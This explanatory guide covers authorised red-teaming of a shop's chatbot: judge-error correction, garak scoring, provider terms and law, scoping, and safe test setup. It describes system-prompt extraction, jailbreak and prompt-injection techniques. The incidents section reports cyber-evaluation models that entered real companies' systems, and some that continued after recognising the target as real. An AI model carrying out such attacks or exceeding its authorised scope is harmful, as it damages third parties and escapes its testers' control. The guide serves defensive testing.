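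The judge in this example is not in fact perfect. Suppose the team has tested it on replies that people had already labelled. Its sensitivity, the share of real leaks that it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of safe replies that it passes, is 0.95. If the true leak rate is θ, the judge flags 80% of the leaks and 5% of everything else, so the measured rate p is:

```
p = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 - θ)
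```

Solving for θ gives the correction recommended in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The correction comes from a 1978 method for using an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is.

```
θ = (p + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
  = (0.15 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 - 1)
  = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%
```

In whole numbers, the 200 replies probably contained about 27 leaks. The judge flagged 30 replies, of which 21 were leaks and nine were false alarms, and it missed six leaks. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above, so the scores understate the difference between well-defended and badly defended chatbots.

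The corrected figure is itself uncertain. If the team measured the judge's error rates on 100 known leaks and 100 safe replies, Lee and colleagues' formula, which includes the uncertainty in those rates, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 22%. At low leak rates, most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so the team should label mostly safe replies, which are also easier to collect. If the known leaks all come from a test copy that gives the code away when asked, they will be easy to detect and the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high.

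The correction works badly with a weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The shop's judge has a J of 0.75, so the correction increases the sampling error in the measured rate by a third. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, J would be 0.30 and the error would more than triple. The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge flagged only 3% of the replies, the corrected rate would be −2.7%, and the team could conclude only that the true rate is probably low.

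False alarms distort hit@5 more than they distort the pooled rate. If a prompt gets five safe replies and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of them is:

```
1 - 0.95⁵ = 22.6%
```

With this judge, a chatbot that never leaks would still score an ASR of about 5% and a hit@5 of about 23%, or roughly nine of the 40 prompts. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies, its false alarms will cluster in fewer prompts and hit@5 will be less inflated. The formula above corrects only the pooled rate. To correct hit@5, a person can read the 30 flagged replies and recalculate the score without the false alarms, but this does not recover the leaks that the judge missed.

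Comparisons between targets can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. On one system, the judge catches more of the failures but also raises more false alarms, so the measured failure rate is 60% for that system and 46% for the other.

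Wan and colleagues found a case in which the choice of detector changed which model looked more vulnerable. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). With OpenAI Moderation, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. With the HarmBench classifier, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, because it missed most of Llama-3's fake news and fake reviews. Larger differences were more reliable. Their second attack, which changes the model's internal workings, beat GCG by at least 58 points under every detector.

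### garak's detector metrics and confidence intervals

garak publishes quality scores for some of its detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the maintainers test them on replies labelled partly by people and partly by a group of language models. The example results file, dated January 2026, covers 38 detectors. For each one it lists the precision (the share of flagged replies that are real failures), the recall (another name for sensitivity) and the F1 score, which combines the two:

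```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

garak ranks detectors by F1 and calls a score above 0.8 excellent and one of 0.2 or below critical. The score depends on how common failures are in the test data. On the shop's 200 replies, the judge has a precision of 71% and an F1 of about 0.75, which is "good". If only 1% of replies were leaks, the same judge would have a precision of 14% and an F1 of 0.24, which is "poor". For the correction above, the team should use the file's `hit_recall` as the sensitivity and `pass_recall` as the specificity, because these do not depend on the mix in the same way.

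The maintainers warn that F1 may mean little for detectors that search for a fixed marker. These detectors work as designed, and a low score mostly shows that some failures do not contain the marker.

When a probe and detector have at least 30 results, garak adds a 95% confidence interval to the ASR. It uses the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. For 30 leaks in 200 replies, the interval would be about 10% to 20%. Garak adjusts the interval for the detector's sensitivity and specificity if it has them. Otherwise, garak treats the detector as perfect, which would make the interval for the shop's home-made judge too narrow.

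The bootstrap only reuses existing results, so it cannot show how other prompts would have performed, and it can mislead when a few prompts cause most of the leaks. Five replies to one prompt give the team less information than single replies to five different prompts, and an interval that treats all 200 replies as independent does not account for this.

### Z-scores and grades

Whether a pass rate of 60% is good depends partly on how hard the attack is. garak therefore compares the target with a reference set of other models, which garak's *Calibration* calls a "bag". The maintainers choose recent models from three size classes, take no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with open weights. For each pair of probe and detector, they calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the models' pass rates. The target's Z-score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

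```
Z = (target's pass rate - mean pass rate) / standard deviation
```

If a target passes a probe 60% of the time and the reference models average 45%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, its Z-score is +1.25. Garak would describe that score as much better than average, although the attack still works 40% of the time. On an easy probe, a target that passes 96% of the time may score below the average because the reference models almost never fail. `PlantedCode` would have no Z-score, because nobody has run it on the reference models.

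garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), modelled on the US military's DEFCON alert levels. garak counts a pass rate below 40% or a Z-score below −0.125 as low. A chatbot that leaks its code in 15% of replies has a pass rate of 85%, well above the first limit. For a real secret, that would be a serious failure, so the team should set its own limit instead of relying on the colour of the grade.

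Garak gives a group of probes the lowest grade that any probe in it received. If four probes get a 5 and one gets a 2, the group gets a 2. An average would be 4.4, which could hide the failure. The disadvantage is that adding probes to a group can lower its grade but never raise it, so a group with 20 probes will tend to get a lower grade than one with three, even if the target is equally robust in both areas.

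### Are garak's scores a benchmark?

These comparative scores seem to conflict with the 2024 paper *garak*, in which the tool's developers called it pointless to treat the results as a benchmark. They argued that configurations differ, and that red teaming should help people make better decisions, which reducing security to success rates fails to do. Yet the paper described its own comparison of seven models' toxic replies as benchmark results.

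garak now ranks targets against other models and offers a summary score, which garak describes as "a rough single number" for the risk a target poses. The developers evidently found that users want to know how their results compare. A Z-score for one probe and detector is a benchmark result in all but name.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for such comparisons to be sound. First, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same goals, definition of success and number of tries. Second, the measurements must be valid, meaning that the prompts and the judge capture the behaviour in question. Published studies often don't meet the second condition. One study counted a request for advice on using adult dating apps as harmful, although an ordinary answer would break no reasonable policy.

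By these conditions, a Z-score is useful if the tester runs the probe with the same settings and detector that garak's maintainers used for the reference models. It is less useful for an application with its own system prompt and filters, because either may cause a difference from the reference models. The summary score is the hardest to defend for comparing applications, because its weights reflect the maintainers' priorities, not the operator's. The 2024 objection therefore still applies to overall scores from customised scans, but it was too broad as a rejection of every comparison.

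### What a clean report does not show

Suppose the team fixes the chatbot, repeats the 200 attempts and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since at that rate 200 independent attempts would produce no leaks about 5% of the time. A plain bootstrap would hide this uncertainty. Resampling 200 passes can only produce passes, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%. At 1,000 conversations a day with similar prompts, a leak rate of 1.5% would mean about 15 leaks a day.

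The zero may also come from the detector. If the team went back to the text search, the chatbot could have given away the code as a riddle in every reply and the scan would still report zero. The simplest check is to read a random sample of the passes. If a person reads 60 and finds no leak, the share of leaks among the passes is probably below 5%. Getting that limit below 1% would require reading about 300, more than this scan produced. The team can also add a few invented leaks, some disguised, to the replies sent to the judge and see whether it flags them.

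The number of scored replies also matters, because garak excludes replies that its detectors cannot score. In an intent-based scan, a result of 0 out of 0 can mean that the target never gave a usable reply, which is not evidence of safety.

Derczynski and colleagues warn that every new model produces new forms of output, and that measuring a detector precisely may require labelled replies from each model. A judge that worked well on the shop's chatbot may miss leaks after the shop changes the underlying model. The team should then label a fresh sample of replies, even if the prompts, judge and code haven't changed.

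## Permission to test: contracts, law and agreed scope

The shop's team has to know that it has permission before it runs its scan. *garak* says that the tool, like Metasploit, can affect production systems, so testers should use both "only with proper authorization". It doesn't specify who has to give that authorization. The shop owns the chatbot, but one company may supply the model and another may run the machines it runs on.

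### Whose permission the shop needs

| Party | What it controls | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, as the application's owner | the system prompt, filters, customer records and provider account | a signed authorisation from someone responsible for them |
| The model provider | the model and its built-in safeguards | terms that allow the planned attacks, or written approval |
| The cloud host | the machines, the network and sometimes access to the model | rules that allow this kind of test and this much traffic |
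| Companies behind connected tools | for example, a payment service | their consent, or a dummy version of the tool |

If the shop hires an outside tester, it can pass on only the permission it has itself. Suppose the tester has a signed letter from the shop and runs every garak probe, including those that ask for malicious code. The prompts reach the provider through the shop's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the company's use of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review to look for violations. A classifier that flags the prompts has no access to the letter. If the provider then suspends the account, the chatbot stops answering real customers.

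Even without a contract with the provider, an outside tester can't assume that the provider's rules don't apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of other companies' applications and customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. A court may or may not hold people to terms they never accepted, but the provider can cut off the account of the company whose application is being tested without going to court.

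The model provider's terms still apply when a customer rents the model from a cloud company. Anthropic (2024) made its usage policy part of the contract for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud. Under that contract, Anthropic received data on how much each customer used the service but not on the content, so it might first have noticed a scan as a jump in traffic.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also set their own rules for cloud customers. The team should check whether its host lets customers test their own resources without asking first, and whether that permission extends to hosted AI models. Permission to look for flaws in a rented server may not cover jailbreaks sent to a model. The team also needs to know how much traffic the host allows.

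Copies of terms go out of date. Databricks, another cloud company, has OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation, but OpenAI has since replaced that version. The team should read each company's own page and save a dated copy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic permit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but define neither phrase. OpenAI also allows customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears in a passage about training rival models, so it is weak support for sending jailbreaks.

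On a strict reading, the planted-code test is unsolicited because OpenAI didn't ask for it. On a narrower reading, the ban protects OpenAI's own models and safeguards, and the shop is testing an instruction it wrote itself. The narrower reading seems more plausible because OpenAI chose to buy Promptfoo, and it would be odd for OpenAI to forbid customers from using that tool to test their own applications. This is still an inference, and a written answer from OpenAI would be safer.

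Even the narrower reading does not allow a full garak scan. Its "do anything now" prompts are meant to switch off the safety training OpenAI gave the model. Its requests for malicious code may also break OpenAI's separate ban on malicious cyber activity, whatever the tester's purpose.

Anthropic is more explicit about the techniques. Its policy names jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples of getting a model to produce harmful content, and forbids users to get around its products' guardrails in this way unless Anthropic has approved it beforehand. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. The planted-code test seems to fall outside this ban too, because KESTREL-4417 is harmless and the instruction to hide it is the shop's own.

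The same policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, or has the owner's permission to test. A tester could easily misread this exemption, which applies only to the section on breaking into computers and networks. The ban on jailbreaking is in a different section, on abuse of Anthropic's platform, and has no such exemption, so the shop's permission doesn't replace Anthropic's.

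| | OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own application | evaluation allowed; no stated exemption for adversarial tests | security testing allowed; no exemption for jailbreaking |
| What needs approval | otherwise prohibited uses, case by case | jailbreaking and prompt injection |
| Possible penalties | loss of access or "other penalties" | a warning, or throttled, limited, suspended or terminated access |
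| Other provisions | users can appeal | a blocked reply is not in itself a violation |

OpenAI may require written terms for an exception, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so approval for the shop would not automatically cover its outside tester. Anthropic lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program, meant for cybersecurity work that its real-time filters might block.

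The terms also apply to the other models in a test. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to get around the guardrails or terms of other platforms. If the team used Claude as the attacker model against a chatbot built on another company's model, it would need to know that that company allows the test. A tester who opened several accounts to avoid detection or a provider's guardrails would also break Anthropic's rules.

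Reusing the results can require permission too. For example, garak stores successful attempts for retraining its attack model, and these contain the target's replies. Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone trains an AI model on its outputs. OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives to its own, but it includes training on labels and scores its models produce. If the shop used an OpenAI model as a judge and trained a replacement chatbot on its verdicts long after the scan, it could still break that rule.

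### What the bounty programmes protect

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws and normally gives them permission to test within limits. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. Anthropic was then starting an invitation-only trial with HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies.

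Both companies now pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many different requests. The target is a set of harmful biological questions. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a special version of the model for authorised attacks. OpenAI runs a private programme with a similar biological challenge and has doubled the reward to $50,000. The previous programme, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), also required participants to keep their prompts, the replies and their findings secret.

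The broader bounties exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March and included attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. A 3% failure rate like the one in the shop's first scan would not qualify, even though it would matter to customers.

OpenAI's older security bounty may protect some research that it does not pay for. In a November 2025 copy of the rules, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from rewards but promises safe harbour (protection from legal consequences) for research on model issues if it follows the policy. The policy also takes precedence over conflicting agreements. However, under the policy researchers must test only systems that are in scope, and issues with the content of replies are "strictly out of scope". A researcher could argue that the safe harbour promise overrides the later ban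 on unsolicited testing, but relying on that argument would be risky.

Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, in rules dated 7 May 2026, and asks researchers to report them by email. It tells researchers not to use tools that generate heavy traffic, and it may close unvalidated reports from automated scanners. Someone who runs a large garak scan and forwards the hit log would be outside these rules in several ways. None of these programmes authorises attacks on the shop's chatbot, because the provider cannot give permission for the shop.

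### When a prompt could break computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. The shop's own team faces little legal risk under the Act when it tests the shop's chatbot with approval. It is harder to say how the Act applies to a customer who tries to extract the code without permission.

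In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his improper purpose did not put the database off limits to him. It left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether contracts and policies can too.

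The shop's customers are allowed to use the chat window, so an adversarial message by itself looks more like the sergeant's search than like a break-in. But the shop has tried to keep the system prompt from them by instructing the chatbot not to reveal it. That instruction is written in words, like a policy, though software applies it most of the time, as it would a technical barrier. *Van Buren* does not settle whether such an instruction should be treated as a policy or as a barrier.

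The customer's legal position is worse if the chatbot can use tools. If a prompt gets the chatbot to fetch another customer's order, the sender has obtained a record that the shop clearly meant to keep from them. The Act also covers people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending a command, which could include someone whose prompt makes an agent delete files.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy guides federal prosecutors, but it does not stop a company from suing under the Act. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Extracting a secret from a model looks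 like ordinary security research, but getting the model to insult someone may not, since that need not expose data or give anyone access to a system.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends more directly on consent. Under section 1, people commit an offence if they make a computer perform any function in order to gain access to data, and they know that the access is unauthorised. They need not succeed or bypass a technical barrier. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent from someone who has that right.

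The House of Lords applied this test in a 1999 extradition case involving an American Express employee. It held that her permission to view some customer accounts did not authorise her to view others. By analogy, permission to ask a chatbot about deliveries may not include permission to extract its system prompt. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the sender knew the extraction was unauthorised, which would be easier if the shop's terms forbade such attempts or the chatbot had already refused.

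The UK Act has two further offences that matter for attack frameworks. One covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it, and could apply to a scan that overwhelms the chatbot. The other covers supplying a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for an offence under the Act. The Act as passed in 1990 had no general defence for good-faith research, so UK testers have particular reason to get written consent.

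### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, which a company could otherwise use to end a study without going to court.

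Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. If only researchers chosen by a company can test its models safely, the company has too much influence over which flaws become known.

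On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which the Justice Department's policy might not cover.

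This protection applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne notes that adopting it doesn't widen the scope of a company's programme. If the shop adopted it, a researcher who attacked the chatbot would be protected from action by the shop, but the model provider could still close their account.

Who should judge good faith is also disputed. HackerOne argues that a company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's bounty rules, which are hosted on HackerOne, offer safe harbour to people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". A researcher who embarrasses the company must then trust it to judge fairly. GitHub makes a firmer promise in its security bounty. It considers research that follows its policy "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,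 whose central question is whether access was authorized.

The main objection to a broad safe harbour is that attackers could call themselves researchers. A provider that sees someone asking for a weapon's design cannot tell from the prompts why they want it. Some replies would also be dangerous for anyone to have, including an honest researcher with poor security. These are good reasons to require advance registration and separate accounts, as Anthropic does for its biological tests, but weaker reasons to ban all unsolicited testing, because most attacks, including the shop's, involve nothing dangerous.

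Private programmes are also a poor substitute for independent research. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the participants and questions, and Anthropic's participants need its consent to publish even a jailbreak it has already fixed. A secrecy agreement may be sensible for tests involving biological weapons, but it would defeat the purpose of an outside evaluation meant to inform the public.

### Where the law requires testing

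Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The duty to test the model falls on its provider. A shop that builds a chatbot on the model does not normally take on that duty, and the duty gives outsiders no right to test the model. The provider's tests can't show whether the shop's system prompt leaks.

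In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for rigorous standards for red-team testing before release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies may still have to test under a contract, for example if a customer or insurer demands it.

### A written scope for the planted-code test

The shop's team should put its permission in a short document before the scan. The entries below are examples.

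| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | measure how often the chatbot reveals the planted code |
| Authority | signatures of the chatbot's owner and the person responsible for the provider account; dated copies of all relevant terms |
| Systems | the test copy of the chatbot at a stated address; not the live site, order database or payment service |
| Accounts | one named test customer and a separate provider key |
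| Dates | 7 to 9 December 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 |
| Attack categories | requests for the code, in plain, translated and encoded form; conversations of up to ten messages; no requests for malware or other harmful content |
| Limits | 1,200 requests to the chatbot, including retries; 30 per minute |
| Contacts | names and telephone numbers at the shop, testing company, provider and cloud host |
| Stop conditions | real customer data or a real secret appears; a tool changes a real order; the provider sends a warning or restricts the account; the live chatbot slows down |

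The limit covers the 600 single-message requests calculated earlier, plus 400 for one ten-message conversation with each of the 40 prompts. The remaining 200 are for retries, which also reach the chatbot. Attacker and judge models need their own limits.

Excluding requests for harmful content keeps the test close to what the providers' terms appear to allow. If the team later wants to run garak's jailbreak probes, it should ask the provider first and amend the document. The team can send a few prompts to test the connection, but only during the agreed hours.

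OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the planning phase in a July draft as setting objectives, assembling the right skills and agreeing on rules of engagement. The shop's document covers the objective and most of the rules, but it does not name the testers or their skills. It should name, for instance, someone who can read the languages of the translated prompts.

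A larger gap appears in the persistence phase, where testers check whether a successful attack can outlast the conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. If the shop's chatbot remembers its customers, an instruction planted on Monday could still affect replies on Wednesday. The scope should either rule out attacks on memory or require the team to reset the test copy after each one. For the impact phase, it should state how far a tester may go after a leak. In the shop's case, the tester should record the reply and not use it to look for other secrets.

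Reconnaissance and mapping need little extra permission, since the shop can give its testers the chatbot's design. In the guide from the Japanese AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), understanding the system and how people use it comes before deciding on the scope. The shop would therefore list every tool the chatbot can call before anyone signs the agreement.

The document also needs to name who receives the report, who fixes the leak and when the team will test again. NeuralTrust describes feeding successful attacks back into the build pipeline, so that each new version of the chatbot is tested against them. Permission for three days in December doesn't cover a scan that runs every night. The shop would need a standing authorisation with its own limits and someone responsible for rechecking the provider's terms. OpenAI posted its latest changes on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November.

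## Running tests without harming people, systems or data

The signed scope document allows the shop's team to attack the test copy of the chatbot for three days in December. An authorised scan can still accidentally issue a real refund, slow down the live site or leave customers' addresses in a log.

### The test copy

The test copy is a staging copy, a separate installation of the chatbot that customers cannot reach. Developers often make one by duplicating the live system along with its settings, so it may still send email through the shop's real account or read the real order database. The team should list every address and key in the copy's settings, because any that also appear in the live system's settings could let a test affect customers.

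If the copy holds real customer records, a successful attack writes them into the log and perhaps sends them to a judge model run by another company. The team should fill the copy with invented customers and orders, and log in with test accounts that have the same rights as an ordinary customer. Invented email addresses should use a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com, because a made-up domain may belong to someone.

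Many customer-service chatbots hand difficult conversations to a human. A full garak scan could therefore send hundreds of abusive messages to the shop's support staff, and one of them could read a prompt about self-harm and believe that a customer was in danger. The team should switch off the handover or direct it to a dummy queue.

A spending cap limits the damage from a faulty configuration. At the prices assumed earlier, the tests in the scope document cost less than $10, even with a judge model reading every reply. A cap of $20 across the test keys leaves room for retries and would stop a runaway retry loop before it became expensive. Some caps only trigger a warning email, so the team should check whether its provider blocks requests at the limit.

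Before the full scan, the team should do a trial run with about five prompts and one reply to each, and then check the systems outside the framework. The order database should be unchanged, the mail account should have sent nothing, and the log should be in the intended folder. Someone should also practise stopping the run.

### Tools and stubs

A successful attack on a text-only chatbot produces only text, but if the chatbot can use tools, the attack may also trigger an action. The model writes a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a £40 refund on a certain order, and the application carries it out. The payment service cannot distinguish a test from a real customer's request, so it sends the money before the detector checks the reply. If garak sends the prompt ten times and it works each time, the shop pays ten refunds.

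The UK's AI Security Institute describes its own precaution in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. When a model under test uses a tool, the institute runs the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems. The shop's team can go further and replace the tools with stubs. A stub is a stand-in that accepts the same request as the real tool, records it and returns a plausible answer. In pseudocode, a stub for email could look like this:

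```
function send_email(recipient, subject, body):
    save conversation ID, recipient, subject and body
    if subject or body contains planted_code:
        mark this conversation as a leak
    return "Message sent"
```

The check for the planted code matters because a chatbot with tools can leak KESTREL-4417 without writing it in the chat. It could email the code to an outside address and tell the customer only that the message is on its way. A detector that searches only the replies would record a pass.

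| Real tool | Replacement | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Email | a stub that saves the message | whether the shop's mail filter would have blocked it |
| Payments | a stub that saves the refund and returns an invented confirmation number | whether the payment service would have rejected the refund |
| Order database | a separate database of invented orders | whether the live database keeps customers' records apart |
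| Web search | a fixed set of saved pages | how the chatbot handles other pages |

A stub therefore supports a narrower finding than a real tool would. The team can report that the chatbot requested an improper refund, but not that the shop would have paid it. If the real tools sometimes return errors, the stubs should too, because a chatbot may behave differently after a failed request.

### Network access and the incidents of 2026

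A stub covers only the tools the team knows about. If the chatbot can run code or open web pages, it may reach other systems directly, so the test machines should be able to connect only to a short list of addresses. For the shop, the list would contain the test endpoint and the model providers.

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations of agents. The models had been told to break into a fictional organisation's computers and had tools to attempt it. A garak scan of a text-only chatbot could not have caused this, but the incidents are relevant to anyone who tests an agent because they began with ordinary mistakes in setting up the tests.

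Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The prompts described the models' environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines, set up by the outside testing company Irregular, were connected to the internet.

In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. In four runs, a model attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another scenario, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, a model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

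On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service during a test by Irregular. Meta blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in News' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public online repositories in the other two.

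These disclosures show that one supplier's mistake can affect several customers at once. They are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail, because *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, attributes them to the same underlying issue. It also traces that issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three different ones.

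The companies also reported that the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous reading, since Gemini was already inside the companies' systems when it stopped, and a tester needs a barrier that works earlier.

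Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the machines had internet access. The shop and its outside tester could easily make the same mistake if each assumed the other had closed the network. Before every run, someone should try to open an outside web page from the test machine and from inside any tool that runs code, and confirm that both attempts fail.

Irregular had checked that its fictional company name did not belong to a real business, but it missed a little-known domain. It now recommends repeating the check before each run because people register new domains all the time. The shop should also repeat the check for any invented supplier in its test documents.

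Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Irregular's instructions included the target's internal addresses, but according to Anthropic the prompt set no limits on where to look. Such limits are easy to add and worthwhile, but they cannot replace a closed network because models do not always follow instructions, as the planted-code test may show.

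Closing the network makes some tests less realistic. Irregular argues that evaluations sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That may be right for measuring how well a model can conduct a cyberattack, but the shop is testing whether its chatbot reveals a code, and saved pages are enough for that.

### While the scan is running

Testing a staging copy can slow down the live chatbot if the two share a service. Even if the test has its own provider key, it may draw on the same account-wide rate limit, and then a fast scan will cause errors for real customers. One message can also trigger several document searches and database queries, so 30 messages a minute may mean well over 100 requests to the systems behind the chatbot. Someone should watch the live chatbot's response times, starting with the trial run.

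A scan will probably set off alerts, because it looks like an attack. The shop's security staff may block the test account, and the framework could then record the blocked requests as refusals. The team should give the staff the scan's dates, the account name and the address the scan will come from, and can also label every request through the `headers` field in garak's configuration.

The security staff should suppress only the alerts that match all of these details. If they ignored every alert for three days, a real attacker could go unnoticed. A shop that wants to see whether its staff would spot an attack can keep the test secret from most of them, but at least one person on duty has to know.

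Someone must also be able to stop the test at any time. Closing the framework prevents new requests, but the application may still be working on earlier ones, and an agent may have further steps queued. The person in charge should therefore be able to disable the test account and revoke the test key, and should do both before closing the framework. They should also keep the logs. Nobody watches a nightly scan, so it needs automatic limits on requests, cost and running time.

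Anthropic writes that real-time monitoring of the conversations would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in late July. Neither of the two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. Such monitoring is difficult, however. Irregular points out that the logs of a cyber evaluation are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools also flag the intended behaviour. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

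A person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six affected runs among the 141,006. Watching for events that should never happen, whatever the prompt, is more effective. For the shop, these include a connection to an address that is not on the list and an email sent from the real mail account. An alert for either event doesn't require anyone to judge whether the conversation looks suspicious.

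### Logs and the people who read them

The files left after a scan can also cause harm. They may contain abusive text or malicious code, and personal data if real records got into the test copy. The hit log also lists prompts that work against the chatbot, which would be especially useful to an attacker until the shop fixes the leak.

The table gives an example of rules that the team could set before the run.

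| Material | Who has access | How long the team keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, settings and software versions | everyone who works on the chatbot | as long as the chatbot is in use |
| Prompts and replies | the testers and the people who fix the fault | 90 days after a successful retest |
| Hit log | the testers and one named developer | until the retest, then with the prompts and replies |
| Real personal data found by accident | one named person | only as long as needed to investigate and to meet legal duties |

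The team should encrypt the test output files in storage and in transit. It should also check where its build pipeline saves them, because many pipelines keep their output where every developer can read it. Deleting the main log may leave copies elsewhere, such as in PyRIT's database, in garak's store of successful attempts, in backups or with the company that runs the judge model.

Keeping the replies for only 90 days conflicts with the aim of making the test repeatable. A reasonable compromise is to keep the prompts and replies from the planted-code test longer, since they contain only invented data, and to apply the 90-day limit to everything else.

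An outside tester and the shop should agree in advance who holds the logs and who may share them. Irregular recommends deciding before an incident how model transcripts will be shared. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for the time being, to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

Opening log files also carries a risk, because a reply can contain terminal control codes or web page code that some programs may execute instead of displaying. Reviewers should use a viewer that shows plain text. Antivirus software may delete a log that contains malicious code, so the team should keep the logs in a folder with its own scanning rules and never run anything from it.

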